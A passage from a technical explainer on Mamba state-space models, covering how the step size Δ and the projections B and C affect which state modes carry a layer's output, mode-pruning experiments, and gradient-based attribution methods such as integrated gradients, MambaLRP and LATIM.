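| trigger | almost 0 | −30 |

At the start, Δ is small enough to keep the first b out of the state, but the trigger is large enough to lift the state above 0 even with this small Δ. This opens the gate for whichever token comes next. Storing a then pushes the state so far down that a second trigger has no visible effect, and the final state matches a. Δ differs each time b appears, depending on whether b would follow the trigger.

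A layer with one mode whose coefficients depend only on the current token can't do this. Zattra and colleagues prove that it fails on some task with three tokens and sequences of length five, the same size as the example, as long as its decay factor stays between −1 and 1. The proof covers Mamba's update with a single mode but not wider layers, and Huang and colleagues have shown that models without feedback can solve induction with more width and additional structure. The positive result doesn't show whether training finds such values or whether they survive rounding, and representing a token by a million gives some reason to doubt both.

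In trained models with more modes, feedback kept its advantage on induction, but gates that read the current token did better on selective copying, where the token shows whether to keep it. A gate that used both feedback and the current token did best overall. Phone-book retrieval would probably also need both, since the name is in the current entry and the request came earlier.

This kind of feedback is less certain to remove the delay. Each gate reads only its own mode, whereas a gate in an LSTM reads the outputs of all the cells. The restriction keeps training efficient. A state-dependent Δ rules out the parallel computation that Mamba uses, and the substitute that Zattra and colleagues adopt is efficient because no mode's update depends on another. But comparing two names involves many modes and channels at once, so lower layers would still have to do the matching. Once they had done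 it at the end of a name, a mode could in principle hold its gate open through the digits, and each digit's representation would not need to carry the result. The longest target in the 2025 experiments had two tokens, while a phone number has ten.

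## Freezing one signal at a time: which part of the state is used

In the phone-book experiments, raising the step size at ten digits was enough to make a model remember them. But the step size doesn't determine which modes hold those digits. In *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, Bhattacharya (2026) measured which modes carry a layer's output on different texts, then froze Δ, B and C one at a time to see which of them changes which modes are important.

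### One contribution per mode

The modes of a Mamba-1 channel never mix (in matrix terms, A is diagonal), and the output gate multiplies their weighted sum by a single number γ_t. The output at token t is therefore exactly the sum of one contribution per mode,

m_i(t) = γ_t C_(t,i) h_(t,i)

plus the direct term γ_t D x_t.

Dropping a mode means leaving its contribution out of this sum, which doesn't affect the other modes. If R is the set of dropped modes, the output at token t changes by the sum of m_i(t) over R. The square of that sum contains a product m_i(t) m_j(t) for every pair of modes in R. Adding these products over the tokens of a window gives the total squared error:

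E²(R) = sum over all i and j in R of G_ij, with G_ij = sum over t of m_i(t) m_j(t)

G_ii is the energy of mode i, the sum of its squared contributions. Each off-diagonal entry G_ij is positive when modes i and j mostly reinforce each other and negative when they mostly cancel. For 16 modes, the 136 different entries of G are enough to compute the exact error for any of the 65,536 possible sets of dropped modes without running the model again.

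In this example, a channel has three modes, the window has three tokens and the direct term is 0.

| Token | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Energy | 6 | 11 | 10 | 11 |

Here G_12 = 6, G_13 = −4 and G_23 = −10. Dropping modes 2 and 3 gives a squared error of 11 + 10 + 2 × (−10) = 1, because they nearly cancel. Dropping modes 1 and 3 gives a squared error of 6 + 10 + 2 × (−4) = 8. If only one mode is kept, choosing the one with the most energy keeps mode 2. The squared error is then eight times as large as when keeping mode 1, which has the least energy.

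Bhattacharya also dropped modes inside five running models, in 4,464 combinations of layer, window and number of modes. The layer's measured error typically differed from the formula's prediction by about one part in a million. The formula covers only one layer, because dropping modes in a layer also changes the input to every layer above it.

### The migration gap

If the same modes matter in every text, one fixed selection should do as well as a new selection for each text. Bhattacharya's fixed selection keeps, in each channel, the eight modes with the highest average energy on a set of calibration texts. The other selection keeps the eight modes with the highest energy in the window itself. The migration gap compares the two:

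ρ = (error when modes are chosen for each window) / (error when one fixed set is kept)

Each error is the square root of the sum of squared errors over a layer's channels and all windows. A ρ near 1 means the same modes matter everywhere, while a ρ of 0.5 means that using the fixed set doubles the error.

Suppose a channel can keep only one of two modes. Mode 1 has an energy of 10 in a window of prose and 1 in a window of code, and mode 2 has 1 and 9. Mode 1 has the higher average, 5.5 against 5, so a fixed selection keeps it if the calibration texts have similar averages. Ignoring cross terms, the fixed selection loses 1 in the prose and 9 in the code, while choosing a mode for each window loses 1 in both. The total losses are 10 and 2, so the gap, measured as the square root of their ratio, is √(2/10) ≈ 0.45.

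In the code window, the fixed set keeps a mode with energy 1 in place of one with energy 9, so its extra squared error is 8. Bhattacharya proves that without the cross terms, the extra error equals this difference in energy for any number of modes. It therefore depends on how many modes change places and how much energy they carry. With the cross terms, choosing modes by energy in each window can do slightly worse than the fixed set, and ρ reaches 1.003 in two late layers of the smallest model.

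The comparison favors the per-window selection, because it uses energies from the same window in which it has to keep the error low. Random fluctuations between windows would also push ρ below 1. The gap therefore measures how much a better choice of modes could gain, but showing that this choice follows the content of the text requires further evidence.

### Eight models and three kinds of text

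Bhattacharya applied this to five Mamba-1 models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, to Falcon Mamba 7B, and to two Mamba-2 models with 130 million and 780 million parameters. The texts were English prose, code and technical writing, cut into windows of 1,024 tokens. Each domain had 32 windows for calibration and 24 for evaluation. Parts of the same document could appear in both sets, which would slightly help the fixed selection.

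The error formula isn't exact for a whole Mamba-2 layer, because the layer normalizes its output after the gate by dividing it by its root mean square (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026, *GHOST*). Removing one mode changes this divisor and so rescales the contributions of all the others. Bhattacharya therefore measured the gap in Mamba-2 before the normalization and tested the effect of pruning on the whole model directly.

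Every model has layers with a large gap. In the most extreme layers, ρ falls to between 0.51 and 0.54 in the Mamba-1 models, 0.48 in Falcon Mamba and between 0.44 and 0.57 in Mamba-2. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1, the gap is concentrated in layers 14 to 17, where the median ρ is 0.70, and the last layers have almost no gap. Layers 16 and 17 are also the ones that draw on the most distant tokens and that the model needs for passkey retrieval. Across the Mamba-1 and Falcon models, only about two modes carry most of a channel's output at the ends of the network, compared with five to eight in the middle, where there is more room for modes to trade places.

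Bhattacharya also compared the sets of modes selected in different windows. The churn between two windows is the fraction of their selected modes that appear in only one of the two sets. In the smallest model, median churn is 0.29 between domains and 0.22 between two halves of the same window. Swapping one mode out of eight gives a churn of 2/9, or 0.22, so even a change of domain typically replaces fewer than two of the eight modes.

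Churn was higher between domains than within them in all 368 layers of the eight models. But the ratio in the pilot study was 1.28, below the 1.5 that Bhattacharya had pre-registered. Bhattacharya therefore treats churn as supporting evidence and relies more on ρ and the freezing experiments.

### Freezing Δ, B and C

To find the source of the gap, Bhattacharya recomputed the contributions of each layer's modes while holding one signal at its average over the texts. The Mamba-1 column gives the median over layers 14 to 17, and the Mamba-2 columns give the median over all layers.

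| Signals | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vary as usual | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| B frozen | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| C frozen | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Δ frozen | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

In Mamba-1, the layer's gap differs from 1 by 0.30. Freezing B removes 0.26 of that difference, freezing C removes 0.14, and freezing Δ removes only 0.02. In the smaller Mamba-2, freezing Δ slightly widens the gap. The result for B also eases the concern about random fluctuations, because with B frozen, choosing modes on the same window that supplies the error gains only 4%.

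One of the two controls froze C and Δ and let only B vary, which gave a gap of 0.87. Bhattacharya concludes that B is "both necessary and largely sufficient", but "largely sufficient" seems too strong. The gap was 0.96 with B frozen, so letting B alone vary restores 0.09 of a possible 0.26, or about a third. B and C together restore nearly everything, as the row with Δ frozen shows. Much of the migration therefore seems to depend on writes and readouts changing together.

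The other control tested whether freezing B had merely changed the overall size of the layer's output. Matching the output energy to the real layer's left the gap almost unchanged (0.964 before and 0.968 after). A single scaling factor for the whole layer would cancel out of ρ anyway, so this control is informative only if the matching scaled channels or windows by different factors.

Freezing is an intervention, so it supports a causal claim about which modes carry a layer's output. It doesn't show how much the model as a whole needs Δ to vary, because Bhattacharya froze the signals only in the recomputed layer and did not measure the effect on the model's predictions. It also differs from holding Δ constant during training, when the other weights can adapt.

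### Why the step size hardly moves the gap

When a Mamba-1 channel writes a token to its state, mode i receives Δ_t B_(t,i) x_t, where Δ_t and x_t are the same for all 16 modes. If B is (2, 1, 0) for three of these modes, the first receives twice as much as the second and the third receives nothing, whether Δ is 0.01 or 1. Only B can write a token to some modes more than others, and only C can favor particular modes when the layer reads its state. *MASCIT* (2026), a classifier for irregular time series, builds on the same distinction between Δ and the projections B and C.

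This isn't conclusive, because Δ can still favor some modes over others in two indirect ways. In Mamba-1, the same Δ makes modes with different A forget at different rates. Δ also weights tokens, so if one token writes only to mode 1 and the next only to mode 2, the mode whose token has the larger step size ends up with more energy. Mamba-2 removes the first effect within a head but leaves the second. The equations therefore allow Δ to shift output between modes, but the experiment showed that it rarely shifts much. A likely reason is that many tokens write to each mode over 1,024 positions, so their different step sizes largely average out.

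Freezing preserves the average step size, which still matters because, together with A, it sets each mode's time constant. The modes that enter and leave the top eight are mostly slow. In the slowest tenth, a typical mode is in the top eight in about 73% of windows if it is usually inside, or about 27% if it is usually outside. For fast modes, the figures are about 92% and 8%. The median energy of the slow modes is also more than ten times that of the fast ones. Bhattacharya suggests that slow modes accumulate writes over long stretches, so their role depends on what the text has written to them.

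### Pruning by step-size activity

If Δ doesn't show which modes matter, it should be a poor guide to which ones a model can do without. *PerfMamba* (Al Asif, Kashaniyan and colleagues, 2025) had proposed using it for this purpose, scoring each mode by its average Δ and removing those with the lowest scores. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, removing up to 30% of the modes lowered accuracy on four multiple-choice tests by 0.7% on average, which the paper calls safe.

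Bhattacharya tested several ways of choosing modes in the Mamba-1 model of the same size. The table gives perplexity on held-out text.

| Choice of modes | 8 of 16 kept | 4 of 16 kept |
|---|---|---|
| None dropped | 12.38 | 12.38 |
| Highest energy in the window being scored | 11.84 | 14.2 |
| Highest average energy, fixed | 14.16 | 19.8 |
| Average strength of writing and reading, fixed | 14.52 | 20.8 |
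| Step-size activity | 52.5 | about 5,000 |
| Random | 127 | about 91,000 |

Ranking by step size beats a random choice but is far worse than every other method in the table. It is hard to tell exactly why, because all 16 modes of a Mamba-1 channel share the same Δ. Their average step sizes are therefore identical, and Bhattacharya doesn't explain how the ranking orders them. Some other rule must have broken the tie, and it could be partly responsible for the poor result. If it kept the fast modes, for example, it would have discarded the slow ones that carry most of the energy.

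Mamba-2 has the same problem, because every mode in a head shares one step size, Δ. Menezes and Kyrillidis point out that scores based on Δ can therefore rank heads but "cannot resolve intra-head state redundancy". Al Asif and colleagues write their score as if each mode had its own Δ, which is not true of either design.

Their good results at 30% don't show that the criterion works, because they did not compare it with random removal. When Menezes and Kyrillidis removed 30% of the modes at random from a larger Mamba-2, with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity rose only from 13.17 to 15.04. Some of the tests may also be insensitive to pruning. Bhattacharya found that pruning half the modes hardly affected accuracy on two of the four tests, PIQA and ARC-easy. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, the fixed energy selection cut the 790-million-parameter model's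 accuracy from 0.63 to 0.41.

Menezes and Kyrillidis instead score each mode by its energy before the output gate, which is the squared state entry times the squared entry of C, summed over the calibration text. Pruning half the modes of the 1.3-billion-parameter model by this score gave a perplexity of 14.23, compared with 14.56 using only the state's size and 16.16 using only C. The score therefore works better when it includes both what a mode contains and how strongly the layer reads it.

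### A selection that has seen the text

At half the state, choosing modes for each window gives a lower perplexity than the full model (11.84 against 12.38). Bhattacharya attributes this to the selection method, which measures the energies over the whole window in a first pass, then predicts the tokens in that same window in a second pass using only the selected modes. The choice of modes can therefore carry information about tokens the model hasn't yet predicted.

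To remove this advantage, Bhattacharya chose the modes from the first half of each window and scored only the second half. Perplexity was then 11.69, compared with 12.19 for the fixed set, 10.37 for the full model and 10.14 when the selection used the scored text itself. Choosing from earlier text therefore gave about a quarter of the apparent gain over the fixed set, and the pruned model was no longer better than the full one.

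A separate fixed set of modes for each domain captured only 2 to 6% of the gain, although a classifier could identify the domain from a layer's mode energies with 99.7% accuracy. Most of the gap comes from changes within a domain, over a few hundred tokens, so the model does not keep one group of modes for prose and another for code.

### How much a layer writes, and where

Retrieval can depend strongly on Δ even if the important modes stay the same. Suppose a target token writes (2, 1) to two modes and a distractor writes (2, −1), before multiplication by their step sizes. Both modes hardly decay, and C is (1, 2) at the question. This readout gives 2 + 2 = 4 for the target's pattern and 2 − 2 = 0 for the distractor's.

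| Step size of target | Step size of distractor | State | Contributions to the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2, 0.9 | 2.2 and 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.2, −0.9 | 2.2 and −1.8 | 0.4 |

Swapping the step sizes reduces the output to a tenth of its original value and removes almost all of the target's memory. But the squared contributions are 4.84 and 3.24 in both cases, so the modes rank the same by energy. The migration gap measures which modes carry the output, and it can fail to detect a complete change in which token they represent.

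The recall circuit in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* doesn't use Δ for selection, and neither do Huang and colleagues' constructions with a constant step size. B writes each value under a compressed code for its key, and C uses the same code to look the value up. Mapping a trained model's state back to the vocabulary roughly recovers the table of keys and values in the text.

The strength of a write matters because compressed codes overlap. Every stored pair that doesn't match the query leaves a small residue in the output, and the sum of these residues typically grows with the square root of the number of pairs. If Δ could multiply the target's write by 4 without affecting anything else, the target would stand out from the residue as clearly as if the layer had stored one sixteenth as many pairs. This would explain how a larger step size can restore retrieval while B and C still do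 the addressing.

B can be important even though, in the patching experiments of Yarden and colleagues, replacing a layer's whole input at the digits, and with it B, did little more than replacing Δ alone. The digits are the same with and without the flag, so B may already send them to suitable modes in both runs. The runs differ in how strongly the layer writes them. Freezing B at the ten digits while leaving Δ unchanged would test this. If the digits then went to the wrong modes, accuracy should fall even with the step sizes from the flagged run.

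## Gradient attribution applied to the same layer

Freezing, patching and scaling change one signal and then measure the effect on the output. Gradient attribution works backward from a chosen output and gives its derivative with respect to every input in a single pass, so there is no need to choose which parameter to examine beforehand. But the derivative for a token adds up all of the token's effects on that output into a single number.

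### Two paths from a token to a later output

Within one layer, everything that token j does to a later output has to pass through the state h_j. The derivative of the channel's output y_t with respect to its own earlier input x_j is therefore

C_t exp(A S) × (dh_j / dx_j)

summed over the modes, where S is the accumulated step size from token j to token t. Differentiating the update rule gives three terms for each mode:

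dh_j / dx_j = Δ_j B_j + Δ_j x_j B_j′ + [B_j x_j + A exp(Δ_j A) h_(j-1)] Δ_j′

B_j′ and Δ_j′ are the derivatives of B_j and Δ_j with respect to x_j. The first term is the value path. With the factors in front, it gives the unrolled weight, which is the product of the write, retention and read factors. The other two terms come from the token's effect on B_j and Δ_j and make up the parameter path. The token's read projection C_j affects only the output at position j, so it can influence later tokens only through higher layers.

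Unlike the value path, which stays within each channel, the parameter path also connects channels. The layer computes Δ, B and C from all its channels together, so a token's value in one channel can change what another channel stores.

The two paths' contributions to the gradient can have opposite signs. Suppose that a mode with A = −1 has a state of 10 when a token with x_j = 1 and B_j = 1 arrives. Its step size Δ_j is 0.5, and z_j, the input to the softplus that gives Δ_j, rises by 1 for each unit of x_j. The value path contributes 0.5 to the gradient. The change in Δ_j adds 0.39 through the stronger write and subtracts 2.39 through the faster decay, so the total is −1.49. If x_j were 0, the step size would be 0.21 and the new state would be 8.07 instead of 6.57. The token therefore lowers the state by 1.51, which is close to the full gradient's estimate, while the value path alone predicts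 an increase of 0.5.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) finds a similar opposition in the training gradient for the weights that produce Δ. That gradient has a positive term for a token's own write and negative terms for the later tokens that erase it.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) score influence by the size of the full derivative. They prove an exponential bound much like Horbatko's, and they measured the score in Mamba models of several sizes. The logarithm of the score fell roughly linearly with the distance between the tokens, both before and during training.

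They also tested this recency bias by corrupting the inputs of models that classify small images read as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 65.8%. A Transformer lost more accuracy from noise at the start than at the end. The experiment confirms that late pixels affect Mamba most, but the noise may have written misleading content, erased the older state through a larger Δ, or both. Neither the accuracy nor the gradient score separates these effects.

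### Three tokens with the same gradient

A token's weight in a later output can be near zero for different reasons. In the example below, the state has two modes, both with A = −1. A fourth token, the query, has a step size of 0.001 and reads the two modes with C = (1, 0.001).

| Token | Δ | B | Write factor | Retention factor | Read factor | Weight at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, written then erased | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
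| 2, held but not read | 6.9 | 0, 0.145 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3, never written | 0.001 | 1, 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.001 |

The value-path gradient is the last column, so it gives all three tokens the same score. The parameters show that token 2's large step size erased token 1. Token 2 is still in the second mode, which the query hardly reads, and the layer barely wrote token 3.

They also show which intervention would restore each token's contribution. Lowering the step size at token 2 to 0.05 would raise token 1's weight to 0.95 without changing token 1 itself, whereas raising token 1's own step size from 1 to 2 would only double its weight, to 0.002. Token 3 would need a larger step size of its own, and token 2 would need a different read projection at the query.

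Adding the parameter path changes the result only for token 2. A small change in its write projection would put some of its content into the first mode, which the query reads. Because token 2 also has a large step size, its full gradient can be large. For token 1, the retention factor of 0.001 shrinks the gradient along both paths. For token 3, the step size is so small that changes in B or Δ have hardly any effect either.

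Gradients of other outputs would also help. Token 2 would get a high weight from a later token that reads the second mode, while tokens 1 and 3 would stay near zero at every later position. To distinguish tokens 1 and 3 by gradients alone, a researcher would need outputs from before the erasure.

### Flat regions of the step size

Gradients can also miss the effect of a change in Δ because softplus is nearly flat for small step sizes. Its slope at input z is sigmoid(z), which equals 1 − e^(−Δ), so at Δ = 0.05 softplus passes back only 4.9% of the gradient that reaches it.

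For a mode with A = −1, a fraction e^(−Δ) of the old state survives, and this fraction falls at a rate of e^(−Δ)(1 − e^(−Δ)) per unit of z. The table compares the drop predicted from this slope with the actual drop if Δ rises to 2.

| Δ before the change | Share kept | Slope with respect to z | Predicted further loss at Δ = 2 | Actual further loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | −0.001 | 0.009 | 0.86 |
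| 0.05 | 0.951 | −0.046 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | −0.239 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

At Δ = 0.05, the gradient predicts about a quarter of the real effect, and at 0.001 about a hundredth. The slope is also close to zero when Δ is large. At Δ = 6.9 it is again −0.001, although lowering Δ to 0.05 would preserve 95% of the old state. A token that erases nearly everything can therefore have almost no gradient through its step size, just like a token that erases nothing. LSTM gates have the same problem near 0 and 1.

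Taking the derivative with respect to Δ instead of z avoids the softplus but introduces a different error. At Δ = 0.05, the slope of the retained share is −0.951, so a linear estimate predicts that raising Δ to 2 removes 1.85 times the old state. This estimate is too high because the real curve flattens as the state empties.

### Integrated gradients

*Integrated gradients*, a method from 2017, addresses saturation by averaging the gradient along a path. *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering language models, names saturation and instability as weaknesses of plain gradients and found integrated gradients the most reliable of the attribution methods it tried. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of coordinate i is

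IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) × ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1

These scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they account for the whole difference between the two outputs.

The baseline should be a neutral input. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attribution methods on molecules, uses all zeros because its networks then detect no pattern. In Mamba, a zero vector differs from a missing token because its step size is the softplus of the bias rather than 0, so the older state still decays at that position.

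If a token has Δ = 2 and the baseline has Δ = 0.05, the path crosses the steep part of the curve, and integrated gradients recover the full loss of 0.82. If both have Δ = 0.05, the path may never leave the flat part. The score is then small, which correctly describes the token's effect relative to the baseline but does not show what a larger Δ would do.

Integrated gradients represent erasure as a pair of scores with opposite signs. Suppose that token 1 contributes 1 to a mode with A = −1, and that token 2 writes nothing but has Δ = 6.9, compared with 0.05 at the baseline. A query then reads the mode with weight 1, and the output is 0.001. With token 1's step size held constant at 1, token 1 gets a score of 0.31 and token 2 gets −0.31. Token 1's score is positive because token 2's step size is still small early on the path, so token 1's content survives there.

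This is more informative than two values near zero. But the score is still one number for the product of writing, retention and reading, so a token that the layer keeps at 31% of its original strength, with nothing else varying, would also score 0.31. Tokens that the layer never writes and tokens that it holds in an unread mode still look alike if the write or read factor is small all along the path.

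### Relevance with constant parameters

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted another attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, to Mamba-1. It starts with an output score and distributes it backward, one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. In its basic form, this is the same as multiplying each input by its gradient. They found that the total changes at three places in a Mamba block:

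- At the SiLU function, z times sigmoid(z), the gradient adds a term for the slope of the sigmoid. MambaLRP treats the sigmoid factor as a constant.
- In the selective layer, it adds terms for the dependence of the decay factor, the write coefficient and C on the input. MambaLRP treats all three as constants.
- At the output gate, it counts the output twice, because both factors depend on the input. The function x², for example, has the gradient 2x, and multiplying by x gives 2x². MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, which splits the relevance equally between the gate and the layer's output.

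Some relevance still goes missing, because the constant biases of linear layers and convolutions have no input to receive it.

To test the relevance scores, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced inputs one at a time, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and tracked the score of the predicted class. The measure below is the area between the two curves, so higher values mean a better ranking. SST-2 is a dataset of movie reviews, and Vim-S is a Mamba model for images.

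| Method | SST-2, Mamba-1.4B | SST-2, Mamba-2.8B | ImageNet, Vim-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | −0.106 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | −0.106 | −0.043 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.322 | 1.217 |
| MambaLRP | 1.248 | 1.157 | 4.715 |

Multiplying inputs by plain gradients did no better here than a random ranking. Of MambaLRP's three changes, the one in the selective layer mattered most. Removing it lowered the measure on SST-2 from 1.978 to 0.577, while removing the change at the output gate lowered it to 1.721 and removing the one at SiLU lowered it to 1.943.

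Including the local gradients of Δ, B and C made the ranking much worse, possibly because of saturation, since replacing a token is a large change and a gradient describes the effect of a small one. The result does not show that tokens have little influence through these parameters. Replacing a token changes them too, so the test covers both paths.

Treating the parameters as constants leaves out the effects a token has by changing them. In the example with an old state of 10, MambaLRP's rule would give the token a positive share based on its value-path contribution of 0.5, although the token lowers the state by 1.51. A token that only erases gets no negative relevance for erasing, and a question gets no credit for setting C, which determines what the layer retrieves.

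In the more realistic phone-book experiments, patching showed that the word "target" helps the model almost entirely by changing the step sizes at the ten digits. Under these rules, relevance could flow from the answer back to the digits, but not through their step sizes to "target". The ranking might therefore identify the digits correctly but give little weight to the word that caused the model to store them. Nobody has tested this directly, because MambaLRP covers only Mamba-1 and the phone-book models are Mamba-2.

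Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also applied MambaLRP to long texts. They had the 130-million-parameter Mamba add ten tokens to each of 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The ten most relevant tokens were mostly near the end, but some were spread throughout the text, which they take as evidence of long-range memory. This finding is compatible with the exponential decay that Wang and colleagues measured, because a few distant tokens can rank high while the typical influence of distant tokens is tiny. A high rank doesn't show how much the output depends on a token, but removing the distant tokens would have tested that.

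### Separate shares for Δ, B and C

In the preprint *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) no longer treat the parameters as constants. They compare the model's run on an image with its run on a reference image and divide the difference in output among the content, Δ, B, C and the direct path D. When two factors of a product both change, each gets half of their joint effect. Each of the three factors in the write ΔBx gets half of each pairwise joint effect that involves it and a third of the joint effect of all three.

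In the example with an old state of 10, the reference is x_j = 0, which gives Δ_j = 0.21. The faster decay removes 2.01 from the state, all of which is attributed to Δ. The write rises from 0 to 0.5, with 0.36 attributed to the content and 0.14 to Δ. The total attribution is therefore 0.36 for the content and −1.87 for Δ, which add up to the true difference of −1.51.

Kakati and Puhan tested the method on two sizes of VMamba, an image model with one mode per channel and no output gate. On 1,000 held-out images, it ranked pixels significantly better than MambaLRP when they replaced pixels with the mean color, but had no clear advantage when they used blurred pixels instead. The two methods differ in other ways, including the use of a reference, so the better result can't be credited to the separate shares alone.

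They caution that shares which add up exactly need not match the effect of changing one component alone. They also planted errors in their code to see which checks would catch them. A wrong derivative for SiLU passed the check that the shares add up and failed only a separate comparison with the true gradient. A share of −1.87 for Δ is therefore part of a consistent division of the difference, but measuring Δ's effect still requires freezing or patching it.

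### Token-to-token maps

The implicit-attention view arranges the unrolled weights in a table, with a row for each output position and a column for each earlier token. Ali and colleagues proposed it in 2024 because the tables resemble the attention maps of Transformers. Every channel has its own table, so a Mamba-1 model with 48 layers and 2,048 channels per layer produces 98,304 tables for a single text.

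*LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) combines these tables into one map per layer. For each pair of positions, it follows the earlier token through the convolution, the state, the output gate and the final linear map to get a vector of contributions to the layer's output. The simplest version of the score is the length of this vector, which has no sign, but another version measures how far the vector supports a particular output token.

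The SiLU after the convolution prevents an exact division into per-token parts, because it acts on a sum over up to four tokens. Pitorro and Treviso approximate the division by applying SiLU to each token's part separately. They also trained models without this SiLU, for which the division is exact, and report similar performance.

The methods were compared on a task in which small models repeat a string of 50 tokens. A good attribution map should highlight the diagonals that link each copied token to its source. On average precision, where 1 is a perfect match, the best version of LATIM scored 0.47 for Mamba-1, compared with 0.36 for implicit attention and 0.22 for MambaLRP. For Mamba-2, LATIM scored 0.86 and implicit attention 0.49.

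For translation, the maps were compared with word alignments made by people. With the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1, LATIM's alignment error on German sentences was 0.46, versus 0.84 for implicit attention and 0.50 for MambaLRP. But the 0.46 comes from LATIM's best layer, while MambaLRP combines all layers. The version of LATIM that also combines all layers had an error of 0.68.

MambaLRP came out ahead in Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' replacement test, where it also beat methods based on implicit attention, but it came out behind in the copying test. The replacement test shows whether the prediction depends on the highly ranked tokens, while the copying and translation tests show whether a map has the pattern people expect, even though the model may not follow that pattern.

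Implicit attention and LATIM both hold Δ, B and C fixed at their observed values. Their maps therefore combine the write, retention and read factors, as the value path does, and omit a token's influence on the parameters. In the three-token example, the query's row would contain the same small weight three times.

### The small gradient in layer 20

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) claim that layer 20 of the 24-layer Mamba restricts the flow of information. They attribute this to the step-size bias, the constant part of z. In conference slides on the same work, Sunku Mohan and colleagues list a small gradient and a very large KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) for this layer. The last column below gives the paper's accuracy results after removing each layer's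 activations.

| Layer | Gradient sensitivity | KL divergence after ablation | Accuracy after removal (63.5% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.811 | 1.0 | 33.0% |
| 20 | 0.072 | 813 | 77.0% |
| 21 | 0.790 | 1.0 | 32.0% |

The paper describes 0.072 as the size of a gradient during training, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the bias, not of an output with respect to a token. Training tends to bring such gradients close to zero for important and unimportant parameters alike. If the loss is (b − 3)², for example, its slope at b = 3 is 0, although setting b to 0 raises the loss to 9. The step size's tiny gradient and enormous effect therefore don't necessarily indicate saturation. In an appendix, the paper also uses "gradient sensitivity" for the effect of small changes in hidden states on the output, with an average of 75.7, so values under this name are not always comparable.

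The KL divergence is harder to interpret. The paper defines it by comparing the model with and without a layer, but one table reports a value of 813, without a unit, for the bias alone. An average of 813 nats per token is hardly plausible, because the altered model would have to assign a probability of around e^(−813) to tokens that are likely under the original. The figure may be a sum over many tokens or a rescaled value.

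The accuracies don't fit the account of a catastrophic loss either. Removing layer 20 improved accuracy, while removing either neighbor roughly halved it, even though both neighbors have a KL divergence of only 1.0. The slides also associate low entropy with a bottleneck, but layer 20 has the highest entropy of the three layers (1.19, against 1.02 and 0.92).

Sunku Mohan and colleagues intervened in layer 20 by multiplying selected activations by 2 or 5. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models. They call these activations "delta-sensitive", but selected them by how much they vary across texts and how much removing them hurts accuracy, without changing Δ. The intervention doesn't change the layer's own step sizes either. It may show that amplifying these activations helps, but it doesn't test the bias.

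The bias also doesn't determine the step size by itself, because the rest of z depends on the token. A direct test would be to shift the bias by the same amount in layers 19, 20 and 21 and compare the model's predictions. Until someone does this, the two numbers aren't evidence that gradient attribution misses a step size that controls the model.

### What a step size leaves out

Unlike a gradient, Δ at a token is the same whichever later output a researcher wants to explain. When a phone book is followed by a question about one person's number, the model computes the step sizes at every digit before it reaches the question, so they cannot depend on whose number is requested. The gradient of the answer can be large for one person's digits under one question and near zero for the same digits under another.

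Δ is also always positive, so it can't show whether a token supports or opposes a prediction. In a movie review, "disgusting" and "wonderful" could have equal step sizes but push the classification in opposite directions. A gradient has a sign, although the value-path example shows that including the parameter path can change it.

The third advantage of gradients is that they account for the rest of the network. Suppose a channel writes a token with Δ = 3, but the output gate multiplies the channel's output by 0.001 at the query. A second channel writes the same token with Δ = 0.05 and has an output gate of 1. With equal B, x, C and retention, the second channel contributes about 17 times as much to the block's output, yet the average Δ would give more weight to the first. A gradient accounts for the output gate and for any later layer that cancels or amplifies the contribution.

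Plain gradients gave near-random results on movie reviews, so these advantages don't guarantee a good ranking. Gradients may be more useful for choosing interventions. A researcher can differentiate the correct answer's score with respect to Δ itself instead of a token. In the phone-book experiment with Nvidia's model, one backward pass would give a derivative for each of the 71,680 step sizes that Yarden and colleagues patched. Multiplying each derivative by the planned change in Δ would estimate which heads matter most, and the researcher could then patch those heads to check the estimate. The estimate could be far off for large changes, for the same reason that the slope at Δ = 0.05 fails to predict the loss at Δ = 2.

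Such a derivative would still combine writing and erasing. A program can separate them by treating the Δ in the decay factor and the Δ in the write term as different variables and computing a derivative for each. Kakati and Puhan's method keeps these two parts separate before adding them. For the ten digits, this would give a first estimate of how much a larger step size helps by strengthening the number and how much by weakening the entries before it.
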